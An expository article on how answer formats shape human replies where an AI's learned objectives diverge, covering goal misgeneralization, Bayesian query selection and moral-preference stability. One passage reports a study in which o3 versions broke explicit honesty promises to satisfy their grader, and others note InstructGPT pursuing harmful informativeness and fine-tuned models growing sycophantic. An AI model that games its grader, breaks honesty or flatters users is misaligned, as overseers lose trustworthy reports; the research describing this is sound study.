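# How question format affects human answers where an AI system's learned objectives disagree

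## Why does an AI system ask people about cases where its learned objectives disagree?

A machine-learning system learns its task from examples, such as actions that earned a reward, demonstrations, or human judgments of its output. The examples don't cover every situation, and more than one objective usually fits all of them. Two such objectives can recommend the same action in every training case but different actions in a new case, which is called a point of divergence. A system's learned objective is the one it in effect pursues, as an observer might infer it from the training data.

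When two learned objectives disagree about a case, the training data cannot settle it, because both objectives fit the data. The most direct way to settle it is to ask a person. A query is a question that the system or its designers ask someone to learn what is wanted. The answer format is the form the reply may take, such as a choice between two options, a rating or a written sentence. This format affects the reply, in some cases considerably.

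### The CoinRun example

CoinRun is a simple platform video game in which the player's character starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the monsters competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Nothing in training had discouraged this, because "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward for the same moves. "Go to the wall" also fitted, but further experiments showed that "go right" described the agent better.

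When a system's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not, the failure is usually called goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) caution in *Goal Misgeneralization* that several goals may be consistent with a system's behaviour in a given setting, and that attributing one of them to the system does not imply that it represents a goal internally or desires anything. The same is true of the term "learned objective".

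Designers can help by varying the training levels, but they have to think of the right variation first. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why ordinary training does not reliably solve the problem by itself. The paper calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (go right) is also optimal for the true goal (get the coin), and "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a set margin. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and ε the distance from the best possible average score at which training may stop, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy passes training and still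 pursues the proxy goal perfectly afterwards. For example, a policy that fails completely on one level in a hundred loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that tolerates a shortfall of 0.01 can accept it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) extended the *CoinRun* example to include asking a person which objective is right. Their agent first learned on levels with the coin at the right, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward information. A proprietary algorithm compared the two sets of experience and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. The agent can then show a person two images, each of a scene that one of the candidates scores highly, and the person selects the reward by picking the image that shows success. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in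 71.7% of 50,000 test levels. An agent that instead maximised the average of the two candidates, without asking, got it in 65.4%. The standard agent got it in 59.1%, only slightly better than the 55.5% of a simple policy that kept moving right and sometimes hit the coin by accident. Using the person's answer therefore improved the success rate by about six percentage points over averaging the candidates, which was itself about six points better than the standard agent.

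*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argued that if two reward functions would produce similar behaviour in the training environment, they should count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote down. In its example, a designer who is thinking only of grass and dirt paths writes a reward that leaves out lava. A reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so a robot that later meets lava should be unsure about it, and can then avoid it or ask for help. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) developed a procedure for asking, which it applied to image and text classifiers. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, one classifier may go by the animal and another by the background. Both will be perfect on the training data, but they will disagree about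 a cow in the desert. The method trains several such classifiers at once and requests labels for the new cases where their predictions differ most. In some of the experiments, a single label was enough to choose between them.

An agent that asks for help only when it is unsure of its next move can ask too late. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of agent in CoinRun, with a second, better-trained agent standing in for the human. Help raised the score, but most of the requests came at the far right wall, after the agent had already missed the coin. Requests at random moments worked better. The agent's internal state seems not to have represented the coin at all, which would explain why a coin in the wrong place didn't make the agent unsure. To ask at the right moment, a system needs at least two objectives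 to compare, which an agent that has learned only to go right does not have.

### The same problem in robots and language models

The problem in the coin example also arises in everyday tasks. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so it passes a laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. The robot cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't mind the cup being near the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. Careful demonstrations can be ambiguous too. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) point out in *GIFT* that a robot that has seen people keep coffee away from a laptop may conclude "avoid laptops" when the lesson was "avoid liquids near water-sensitive objects". Carrying a dry plate past the laptop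 would be a point of divergence, because only the first rule would keep the plate away.

In language models the examples are largely human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare or rate a model's replies. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model still produces scores in cases that the annotators' judgments leave open. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, among their cases of goal misgeneralization. The intended goal was to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model's behaviour fitted the goal "be informative, even when harmful".

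A more recent case shows a limit to what asking people can do. A model that tries to please its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) and a model that does what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned copies of them on two sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the second, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred task completion. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% of the time after training on the second. An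 earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time.

More human answers would not necessarily fix this. If the answers go into the grader, a model that tracks the grader will track the improved grader too, and training will have no behaviour to penalise. A query can establish which outcome people want, but no answer format will determine whether the system pursues that outcome for its own sake.

### Ambiguity for the learner and ambiguity for the person

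Anyone who knows the game can answer the CoinRun question at once. The case is ambiguous only to the learner, so people would probably give the same answer whether the question used two pictures, a rating scale or an empty text box.

Other cases are hard for the person as well. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a robot that learns from comparisons how fast its user would like it to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would cut the range in half, but no user can tell these speeds apart. They consider a query good if the robot cannot predict the answer and the person can give it with confidence.

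The speeds are hard to choose between because the person cannot see the difference, but people can also see a difference clearly and still not know what to say. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In one pair, patient A had waited five years and would gain ten years of life, while patient B had waited three years and would gain twenty, leaving aside differences in dependents, working hours and weight. Suppose a system had learned from past decisions in which the patient with the longer wait always had more years to gain as well. "Longest wait first" and "most years gained first" would fit those decisions equally well but disagree on this pair, as with the misplaced coin. The person asked to choose may have no answer ready. Some people will form a preference on the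 spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which psychologists call a constructed preference. Others will tick a box without holding any opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. The format matters most in such cases because it is part of what the person has to work with.

The learner's own calculations cannot distinguish the two kinds of case. Two objectives may disagree as sharply over the coin as over the kidney, and the size of the disagreement measures only the learner's uncertainty. The formal theory does not help much either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward signal in favour of the true goal where the goals disagree, but they concede that in practice the signal may be wrong in such corner cases. When the signal is a person's answer, the assumption of reliability is safe enough for the coin but in doubt for the kidney.

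### One case in six formats

The kidney pair can go to a person in at least six ways. The replies in the table are invented.

| Format | Query | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which patient should get the kidney, A or B? | B |
| Likert rating | "Patient B should get the kidney." How far do you agree, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely)? | 5 |
| Free text | Who should get the kidney, and what decides it? | B has more to gain, but I feel bad about A's wait |
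| Concrete hypothetical scenario | The system gives the kidney to B. A, after five years on the list, goes on waiting. Should it act like this? | No |
| Strength and confidence ratings | You chose B. How much better is that choice, and how sure are you? | Slightly better; fairly sure |
| Explicit "can't tell" option | A, B, or can't tell? | Can't tell |

The six formats can be combined. A strength rating, for example, has to accompany a choice, and a designer can add "can't tell" to almost any question. A comparison without that option is a forced choice, a question that accepts only the listed answers. Strength and confidence are separate, since a person may be quite certain that B is only slightly better. The concrete scenario differs from the other formats because it changes what the person looks at more than how they reply. It still belongs with them because a designer has to choose between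 showing people a system's hypothetical behaviour and asking them about principles.

The formats can also serve different purposes within one interview. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) began with open questions about which features of a kidney patient should count. It then took two features that a participant had named as relevant and built a comparison in which one favoured patient A, the other favoured patient B, and everything else was equal. The open question showed what mattered to the participant, but only the comparison showed what the participant would give up for it, which is the information a learner needs where its objectives disagree.

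### Four measures of a good answer

Test-retest agreement is how often the same person gives the same answer when asked a question again. Inter-annotator agreement is how often different people give the same answer to a question. Validity is whether an answer measures what the learner treats it as measuring. Informativeness is how much an answer reduces the learner's uncertainty about which objective people intend. It is measured in bits, and a fully reliable choice between two equally likely objectives yields one bit. These four qualities often occur together, but any one can be low while others are high.

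In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, 53% of the choices for the kidney pair above went to patient A and 47% to patient B. Yet on average each participant, asked repeatedly over two weeks, made his or her usual choice about 86% of the time. The split, which could look like noise in the pooled answers, comes mostly from people with fairly steady views who disagree with one another, so collecting more answers from more people would not remove it.

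Annotators can agree with themselves and with each other while their answers have low validity. If annotators asked to pick the more helpful of two replies always picked the longer one, their answers would be consistent but would measure length rather than helpfulness. Something similar happened in *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on language models fine-tuned to people's preferences. The length of a reply predicted how well people liked it, and the fine-tuned models wrote longer replies than the models they came from. The fine-tuned models also scored half a point higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale. Because a longer reply is sometimes the more helpful one, validity is much harder to check than agreement. Checking it requires an independent standard for the right answer, and there may be none for contested cases.

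An answer can also be stable, unanimous and correct, and still be useless to the learner. If people see a CoinRun level with the coin in its usual place at the far right and are asked whether the agent did well to go there, everyone will say yes, every time. Both objectives predict that answer, so it doesn't help the learner choose between them. The question about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second has a different problem. The learner can't predict which the person will pick, but the answer provides little information because the person is guessing.

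Most of the evidence on how question formats compare comes from annotators who judged language-model replies for training data, from moral psychology and from survey research. In nearly all of that work, researchers had not first identified two objectives and looked for a case where they disagreed. We can therefore only infer whether the findings apply to such cases. They may not, because cases chosen for a conflict between two sensible objectives are probably harder for people than cases picked at random.

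*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports an experiment in which the queries concerned an objective that earlier teaching had left uncertain. Twelve participants compared pairs of movements by a simulated robot arm carrying a mug. They were told the four aims, which were to keep the mug upright, low over the table, away from the laptop and away from the person, so their answers could be checked against an independent standard. In half of the conditions, a sentence before the queries named the aim the robot was uncertain about. After ten queries, the robot had recovered the assigned objective significantly better with the sentence than without it, and participants found the queries easier to answer. The study shows that the presentation of a query matters where learned objectives disagree, but every query asked for a choice between two movements, so it did not test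 how choices compare with ratings or free text.

The sentence naming an aim also had drawbacks. One participant was unsure how much weight to give that aim against the others, and another preferred to balance the aims without help. The simulations partly support these concerns. When simulated answers reflected only the named aim and a single aim had been left open, the robot learned quickly at first but then got worse, because the answers didn't show how to trade that aim off against the rest.

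## How much can one answer tell the system?

A single answer makes one objective more probable and the others less so, but it rarely settles which objective people intend, because people slip, misread the options or change their minds. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. The learner multiplies the probability each objective had before the answer by the chance that a person with that objective in mind would answer that way, then rescales the results to add up to one.

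In the kidney pair, patient A has waited longer and patient B would gain more years. Suppose the candidate objectives are "longest wait first" and "most years gained first", each with a probability of 0.5, and that people pick the patient favoured by the intended objective 85% of the time. If someone picks A, the weight of "longest wait first" becomes 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 and the weight of "most years gained first" becomes 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. Dividing both by their sum, 0.5, gives probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. A second, independent answer for A raises the probability of "longest wait first" to about 0.97. If people picked the favoured patient only 60% of the time, that probability would be 0.60 after the first answer and about 0.69 after the second.

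Wrong answers cancel right ones, so a learner needs many more answers when fewer of them are correct. If it keeps asking until one objective reaches a probability of about 0.97, it needs fewer than three answers on average when 85% are correct, but more than forty when 60% are.

These figures assume that answers are independent given the objective, so a mistake in one answer does not make a mistake in the next more likely. This assumption is common in reward learning. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), for example, treats each response as depending only on the current question and the person's objective. But wording that misled a person once will probably mislead them again, and the learner would then reach 0.97 from effectively one piece of evidence. The accuracy figure matters just as much, and high test-retest agreement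 does not guarantee accuracy. If the learner assumes 85% accuracy and the truth is 60%, two agreeing answers will take it to 0.97 when they justify only 0.69.

### Predicting an answer from values

Most systems that learn from comparisons get the accuracy figure from the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. In this model the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference in value between them:

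P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

When the two options have equal value, the formula gives a 50% chance of picking either one. The chance that the person picks the better option rises to 55% at a difference of 0.2, 60% at 0.4, 85% at 1.73, and more than 99% at 5. Many versions multiply the difference by a "rationality" coefficient, which is high for a consistent chooser and zero for someone who answers at random.

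Comparisons cannot show how good either option is, because the formula uses only the difference between their rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Replies worth 3 and 1 produce the same choices as replies worth −50 and −52, so a reward model trained only on comparisons can rank two replies correctly without indicating that both are terrible.

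In RLHF, developers fit the reward model by adjusting its values until the formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices annotators made. The same formula can be used to predict an answer under each candidate objective. If "longest wait first" scores giving the kidney to A 1.73 higher than giving it to B, the predicted probability of the answer "A" is 0.85. If "most years gained first" scores B higher by the same amount, that probability is 0.15.

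### Measuring the answer in bits

With a forecast from each objective, the learner can calculate what an answer will be worth before asking. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). It is 1 bit at 50%, 0.61 bits at 85% and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information gain is the entropy of the answer minus its average entropy once the objective is known:

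information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the objective)

For the kidney pair, the learner assigns the two objectives equal probability, so its overall probability for "A" is the average of 0.85 and 0.15, or 0.5, and the answer has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the objective would make the answer predictable with 85% confidence and reduce the entropy to 0.61 bits, a gain of about 0.39 bits. If the objectives instead predicted "A" with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the entropy would still start at 1 bit, but knowing the objective would barely reduce it. The gain would be about 0.007 bits, less than a fiftieth as much.

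| How often people are right | Probability after one answer | After two that agree | Expected information in the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.007 bits |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.03 bits |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.12 bits |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.39 bits |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.71 bits |

The gain is zero whenever both objectives give the answer the same probability, as they do when the coin is in its usual place or the person is guessing. The gain also shrinks as the learner becomes more certain. After one answer has moved the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15, a second, equally reliable answer adds about 0.21 bits, compared with 0.39 for the first.

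### What the answer format allows

An answer cannot carry more information than its entropy, which is highest when every possible answer is equally likely. A choice between two options can therefore carry at most 1 bit, and a rating with k points at most log₂ k bits, or about 2.8 bits for a seven-point scale.

Noise keeps real answers well below these ceilings. A seven-point rating would carry 2.8 bits only if people used all seven points equally often and the objective determined exactly which point they chose. If someone picks the intended point half the time and one of its two neighbours otherwise, the rating carries about 1.5 bits less.

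The learner's uncertainty also limits how much an answer can tell it. If two objectives are equally likely, an answer can provide at most 1 bit about which is right, whether it is a tick or an essay. In that case, the extra points on a scale are useful mainly if they show which answers deserve more trust. Suppose half of the answers come from people who are right 97% of the time and half from people who are right 73% of the time. Together they are right 85% of the time, as before. If the ratings showed which group each answer came from, the average information per answer would rise from 0.39 to 0.48 bits.

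Richer formats can provide more information when there are many candidate objectives. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught a program to tell positive words from negative ones, which meant estimating about 300 numbers. They compared three kinds of query: labelling one word as positive or negative, picking the most positive or most negative of four words and labelling it, and ranking four words and marking where the positive ones end. A label can carry at most 1 bit, a selection 3 bits, and a ranking, which has 120 possible answers, about 6.9 bits. The program needed 1,310 labels, 468 selections or 191 rankings to reach 75% accuracy.

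People take longer to answer richer queries. In a crowdsourced experiment, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated average response times of 4.4 seconds for a label, 6.5 for a selection and 17.3 for a ranking. Multiplying these times by the number of queries needed gives roughly 95 minutes of labelling, 51 of selecting or 55 of ranking, so rankings lose their large advantage over selections when compared by the time people spend. They therefore recommend choosing queries by bits per second. The answers came from simulated annotators, whose scores for each word followed the spread of real people's ratings. The simulation doesn't account for tired people, who might rank four words less carefully than they label one.

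A free-text reply has no simple limit on how much information it can carry, because there is no fixed list of possible replies to count. But it is hard to use, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of that exact reply under each objective. It is easy to state how often a supporter of "longest wait first" should pick A, but much harder to state how often the same person would write "B has more to gain, but I feel bad about A's wait". In practice, another model has to interpret the sentence, and its errors add to the person's.

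### When the most uncertain question is the wrong one

An obvious strategy for a learner that can choose its own queries is to ask the question whose answer it is least able to predict. By 2017, robotics researchers had turned this idea into a method called volume removal, which treats the learner's belief as weight spread over the possible objectives. Each answer multiplies the weight on every objective by the chance of that answer under that objective, as in Bayes' rule but without the rescaling. The method selects the query that should remove the most weight.

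The kidney example shows the flaw. The answer "A" left weights of 0.425 and 0.075, which removed half of the original weight. If a query instead offered two identical options, both objectives would predict each answer with a probability of 0.5, and either answer would leave weights of 0.25 and 0.25. That also removes half of the weight, so volume removal scores the two queries equally. But after the query with identical options, rescaling returns the probabilities to their starting values of 0.5 and 0.5.

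Bıyık and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a query made of identical options always achieves the best possible score for volume removal. They attribute the method's success in earlier experiments to the difficulty of finding the best-scoring query, which usually makes the search stop at a more useful one.

They proposed choosing queries by information gain instead. Information gain is the entropy of the answer, which measures how unsure the robot is of what the person will say, minus the entropy that remains once the objective is known, which measures how unsure the person will be. It is large for questions that the robot can't predict but the person can answer easily. An identical pair now scores zero, the lowest possible score. The formula needs no separate term for easiness, and computing it takes about as much work as volume removal.

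Suppose the user's ideal speed for the robot could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, and an option loses one unit of value for each metre per second between it and the ideal. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 tests whether the ideal is above or below 5, and so does a choice between 2.5 and 7.5. Volume removal scores the two questions equally. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, a user with an ideal speed of 8 picks the better option 55% of the time in the close pair and more than 98% of the time in the wide one. Averaged over all ideal speeds, an answer gives about 0.007 bits of information for the close pair and about 0.74 for the wide pair.

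### Testing the remedy on people

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal and information gain with 15 participants on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, and with 12 participants on a real robot arm. Participants first ranked the features of the task by importance, which encouraged them to answer consistently. Each then answered 30 forced-choice questions about pairs of movements. Each method chose 15 of the questions, which appeared in random order, and participants did not know which method had chosen a question. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the options apart.

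Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. They also reported significantly fewer indistinguishable pairs in the two simulated tasks, though not with the real arm. At the end of the simulated tasks, they watched two movements, each optimised for the reward that one of the methods had learned from their answers. They significantly preferred the one from information gain. This preference is the most important result for a learner, because easier questions would be of little use if the robot learned less from them. It comes from only 15 people, on tasks with four features each, where the main difficulty was that two movements looked alike or equally good.

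The 2020 journal version added demonstrations. The robot first forms a belief from movements the person has shown it, then uses comparisons to resolve what the demonstrations left uncertain. In simulations of three tasks, a robot with one demonstration and 10 comparisons learned as much as a robot with 20 to 35 comparisons and no demonstration. But poor demonstrations could make learning worse. On the robot-arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one.

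The journal version also dropped the 2019 paper's claim that picking the most informative question at each step comes provably close to the best possible sequence of questions. Bıyık and colleagues now concede that information gain has no such guarantee, because it lacks a mathematical property that the proof requires when later questions depend on earlier answers. The method may still work well, as it did in the experiments, but a much better sequence could exist.

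In both versions, the designer assigns each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when no question is expected to provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. If the penalty were equivalent to 0.25 bits, the robot would ask about the kidney pair once, for an expected 0.39 bits, but not a second time, for an expected 0.21.

### Newer models of human error

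The method's weak point, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge, is that it calculates the person's uncertainty from a model instead of measuring it. Several later papers try to improve the model or check it against people.

*DAPPER* (2025) tested how well people can tell robot behaviours apart. The experimenters named a target feature so that each comparison had a correct answer, and they varied how much the two behaviours differed. Participants judged about 60% of the most similar pairs to be indistinguishable. When they expressed a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the difference passed a certain size. This supports the basic Bradley-Terry assumption that errors become rarer as differences grow, at least for differences that people can see.

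People may also decline to answer. *CLARIFY* (2025) let human labellers skip unclear pairs, and its method of choosing clearer ones increased both the share of queries answered and the accuracy of the answers. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) weighs a question's expected information against the estimated chance of a reply. If half of the people asked do not reply, a question worth 0.39 bits when answered yields about 0.2 bits on average. Some models go further and treat "I don't know" as an informative answer. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) changes the formula for response probabilities so that any method of choosing queries, including those that do not use information gain, can account for human error.

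Language-model developers face the same problem on a larger scale. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) describes a method that trains several reward models on the same judgments. The language model writes 20 replies to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the reply it scores highest. Prompts with split votes go to a judge, and the reward models label the rest. A filter discards pairs of replies when the individual reward models typically give neither reply more than about a 71% chance of being preferred. Choosing prompts by disagreement gave better results than sending prompts to the judge at random at the same overall rate. Removing the filter made only a small difference, but the judge was another reward model that always gave the same answer to the same pair, so there were no human errors for the filter to prevent.

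*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) gives better evidence that the distinction matters, from an experiment with image labels. The experimenters knew the exact probability of each label for each image, so they could separate the uncertainty that more data would remove from the ambiguity of the image itself. For the same number of labels, choosing which images to label by removable uncertainty improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing them by total uncertainty.

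Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the most informative pairs to ask about are near-ties, where the two replies have almost equal value, because they are the most ambiguous. Their goal is to predict the preferred reply in every pair of a fixed collection. A rough estimate of the difference in value is good enough for this if it is clearly above or below zero, but even a precise estimate needs more answers if its margin of error includes zero. The argument is sound for that goal if choices follow the paper's model exactly, no pair is a perfect tie, and the learner can ask as often as necessary. If people pick the better reply 55% of the time, a learner that asks only about that pair needs more than 150 answers on average to be 97% sure which reply is better. If the 55% reflects confusion about the question instead of a faint preference, the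 extra answers may not help at all.

Information gain can also choose queries poorly when there are very many features. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared ways of choosing queries in a simulated human-robot system. To reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%, the learner needed 958 random queries, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a rule that concentrates on unresolved boundaries between preferred and rejected outcomes. The suggested explanation is that information gain tends to select queries from regions with little data, where candidate objectives disagree because each extrapolates differently. These disagreements are real, but resolving them may help little in the cases the system will actually meet. Noise in the answers increased both the number of queries needed and the relative advantage of choosing them carefully.

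Merker and colleagues model inattention, a different source of error from similarity. Their version of Bradley-Terry gives each feature of the task a coefficient for how much the person attends to it when answering a given question. If the coefficient is zero, the answer carries no information about that feature. Their robot also discards what the demonstrations seemed to show about any feature the person had neglected. In simulations, it scored 13% higher after five queries than a robot using standard information gain, which had to use its early questions to correct false impressions.

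All of these models still leave out people whose objective is not among the candidates. In the kidney example, each candidate strongly favours a different patient, so the question scores as both informative and easy on information gain. Someone who cares about both waiting time and years gained may find the question very hard. The learner would still move from 0.5 to 0.85 after that person's answer, although neither candidate describes what they want.

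Adding a third candidate that balances the two considerations makes a different pair more informative. If the three are equally probable and the balanced one predicts a 50% chance of choosing each patient, the expected information from the kidney pair falls from 0.39 to 0.26 bits. In a pair where A has waited slightly longer but B would gain far more years, "longest wait first" still favours A, but the other two objectives favour B. If each objective predicts a probability of 0.85 that the person will choose the patient it favours, the expected information is about 0.35 bits. The learner would ask about that pair first, and a person who cares about both considerations could answer it easily.

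## Do people give the same answer twice on contested cases?

People usually give the same answer twice on contested cases, though less often than on easy ones. When researchers put the same hard moral choice to a person many times, the person departs from their usual answer about one time in seven, compared with at most about one time in a hundred on easy choices. It is harder to establish why an answer changed, because someone with a weak preference, someone who has changed their mind and someone who never had an opinion can all pick A on Monday and B on Thursday.

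### The same patients for two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues ran two small studies in which participants chose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The pairs were simple in the first study and more complicated in the second.

The researchers measured stability as the share of a participant's answers to a given pair that went to the patient they chose most often. Someone who picks the same patient in eight sessions out of ten has a stability of 80%. In the second study, average stability was 99% or more for uncontroversial pairs and about 86% to 88% for controversial ones. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to controversial pairs 10% to 18% of the time.

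These percentages should be compared with what random answers would produce. Stability cannot fall below 50%, because the usual answer is the more frequent one, and random answers tend to score higher than that. A person who answered by tossing a coin in each of ten sessions would score about 62% on average, because the tosses usually don't split evenly. With only two sessions, the average would be 75%. A stability of 86% over ten sessions is therefore a little under two-thirds of the way from coin-tossing to perfect consistency.

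An average stability of about 86% can also result from very different patterns of answers. Everyone might give their usual answer 86% of the time, or 63% of people might always give the same answer while the other 37% choose as if by coin toss.

Test-retest agreement, the chance that two of a person's answers match, is lower than stability, the chance that a person gives their usual answer. If a person gives their usual answer with a probability of 0.86, the chance that two answers are both usual or both unusual is 0.86² + 0.14², or about 0.76. If stability varies between people but averages 86%, average agreement is between 76% and 86%.

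How consistently people answer limits how accurate a single answer can be. If a person's usual answer always reflects the objective they intend, a single answer will be right 86% of the time, close to the 85% in the earlier kidney calculation, and will give the learner about 0.4 bits of information. The 99% figure for uncontroversial pairs is of little use to the learner, because sensible objectives seldom disagree about those pairs.

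### Which answers change

Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often on pairs they found more difficult and took longer to answer. They also fitted a separate decision model to each person's answers from each session, and the same person's models differed between sessions.

Several of the same researchers repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). They analysed responses from 404 people who had passed every attention check and completed three to five sessions. Each session contained 60 pairs of kidney patients, each described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of them, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The other four pairs were more conflicted, and in the hardest two, four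 features favoured each patient. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair, and it was significantly lower for the two lopsided pairs.

Keswani and colleagues calculated difficulty from each person's other choices instead of asking about it. They used a model of those choices to score every patient, and counted a pair as difficult for that person if the two scores were close. Answers were less stable for difficult pairs, for people whose choices drew on many features at once, and, to a modest extent, for people who took longer to answer. They conclude that the instability is more than random noise, because it follows from how people decide.

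Under the Bradley-Terry model, even someone whose values never change will answer less consistently on harder cases, because their answers vary when the options are nearly tied. So an unstable answer may reflect a weak but real preference.

Some people seem to have changed how they decided. Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often a person's models agreed, beyond chance, on 10,000 randomly generated pairs. Some disagreement was inevitable, because 60 choices are too few to estimate eight weights precisely, so even an unchanging person's models would differ a little. But agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12) but statistically significant, and estimation error alone would not make distant sessions differ more than neighbouring ones.

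People whose answers were stable tended to simplify over the sessions, relying more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been tired, in which case their first answers are the better guide, or still forming a view, in which case their last answers are. Another group, 153 of the 404 people, had unstable answers and unstable models, and the weights they gave to the features kept shifting. Models trained on one person's answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the steadiest one. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer that the person might not repeat.

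Whether repeating a query helps depends on why answers change. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time and the exceptions are independent slips, the majority of three answers will match the usual one about 95% of the time. If the person's view is shifting, the majority mixes old and new views. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can seldom tell which is happening from choices alone, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

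Instability matters even more when a learner chooses each query based on earlier answers, since a slip can then affect the next query. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated this approach in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* and found that it remains workable if answers are only slightly unstable and the learner's candidate models can roughly represent the person's preferences.

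### No opinion, or an opinion formed on the spot

Survey researchers and psychologists had studied unstable answers for decades before anyone trained a language model on them. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply two ideas from that research to RLHF.

The first is the non-attitude, which they trace to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 Converse reported that when interviewers asked the same people the same political questions at different times, the answers to several questions correlated only weakly. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A learner can infer nothing about a person's values from such an answer, and averaging many of them does not help.

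The second is the constructed preference, which the psychologist Paul Slovic described in a 1995 review. In this account, people don't carry a complete ranking of options in their heads, so the wording of a question can change what they prefer. For example, people make different choices when the same treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". The answer format can have a similar effect. In some experiments, people chose option A over option B but rated B higher when they judged the two separately.

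A constructed preference carries some information. In the kidney example, someone who picks B after thinking about years of life gained does care about years gained, even if a reminder of A's long wait would have led to a different choice. They may give weight to both considerations without having settled how to trade them off. A learner that takes the answer as support for "most years gained first" correctly learns that the person values years gained, but what it learns about the trade-off, which the question was meant to measure, is unreliable.

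### Telling them apart

Ghafouri and colleagues propose asking for the same judgment more than once, changing conditions that should not affect the answer of someone with a settled view. The table shows three of their tests applied to the kidney pair.

| Test | Kidney example | What a changed answer suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item | Ask again in a later session | A non-attitude | A near-tie, or a change of mind |
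| Reword it | Ask who should "get the kidney", then who should "have priority" | A preference that the wording helped to construct | Wordings that differ in meaning |
| Change the order | Show patient B on the left instead of the right | Satisficing, meaning the person takes the first acceptable answer to save effort | A near-tie that position was enough to tip |

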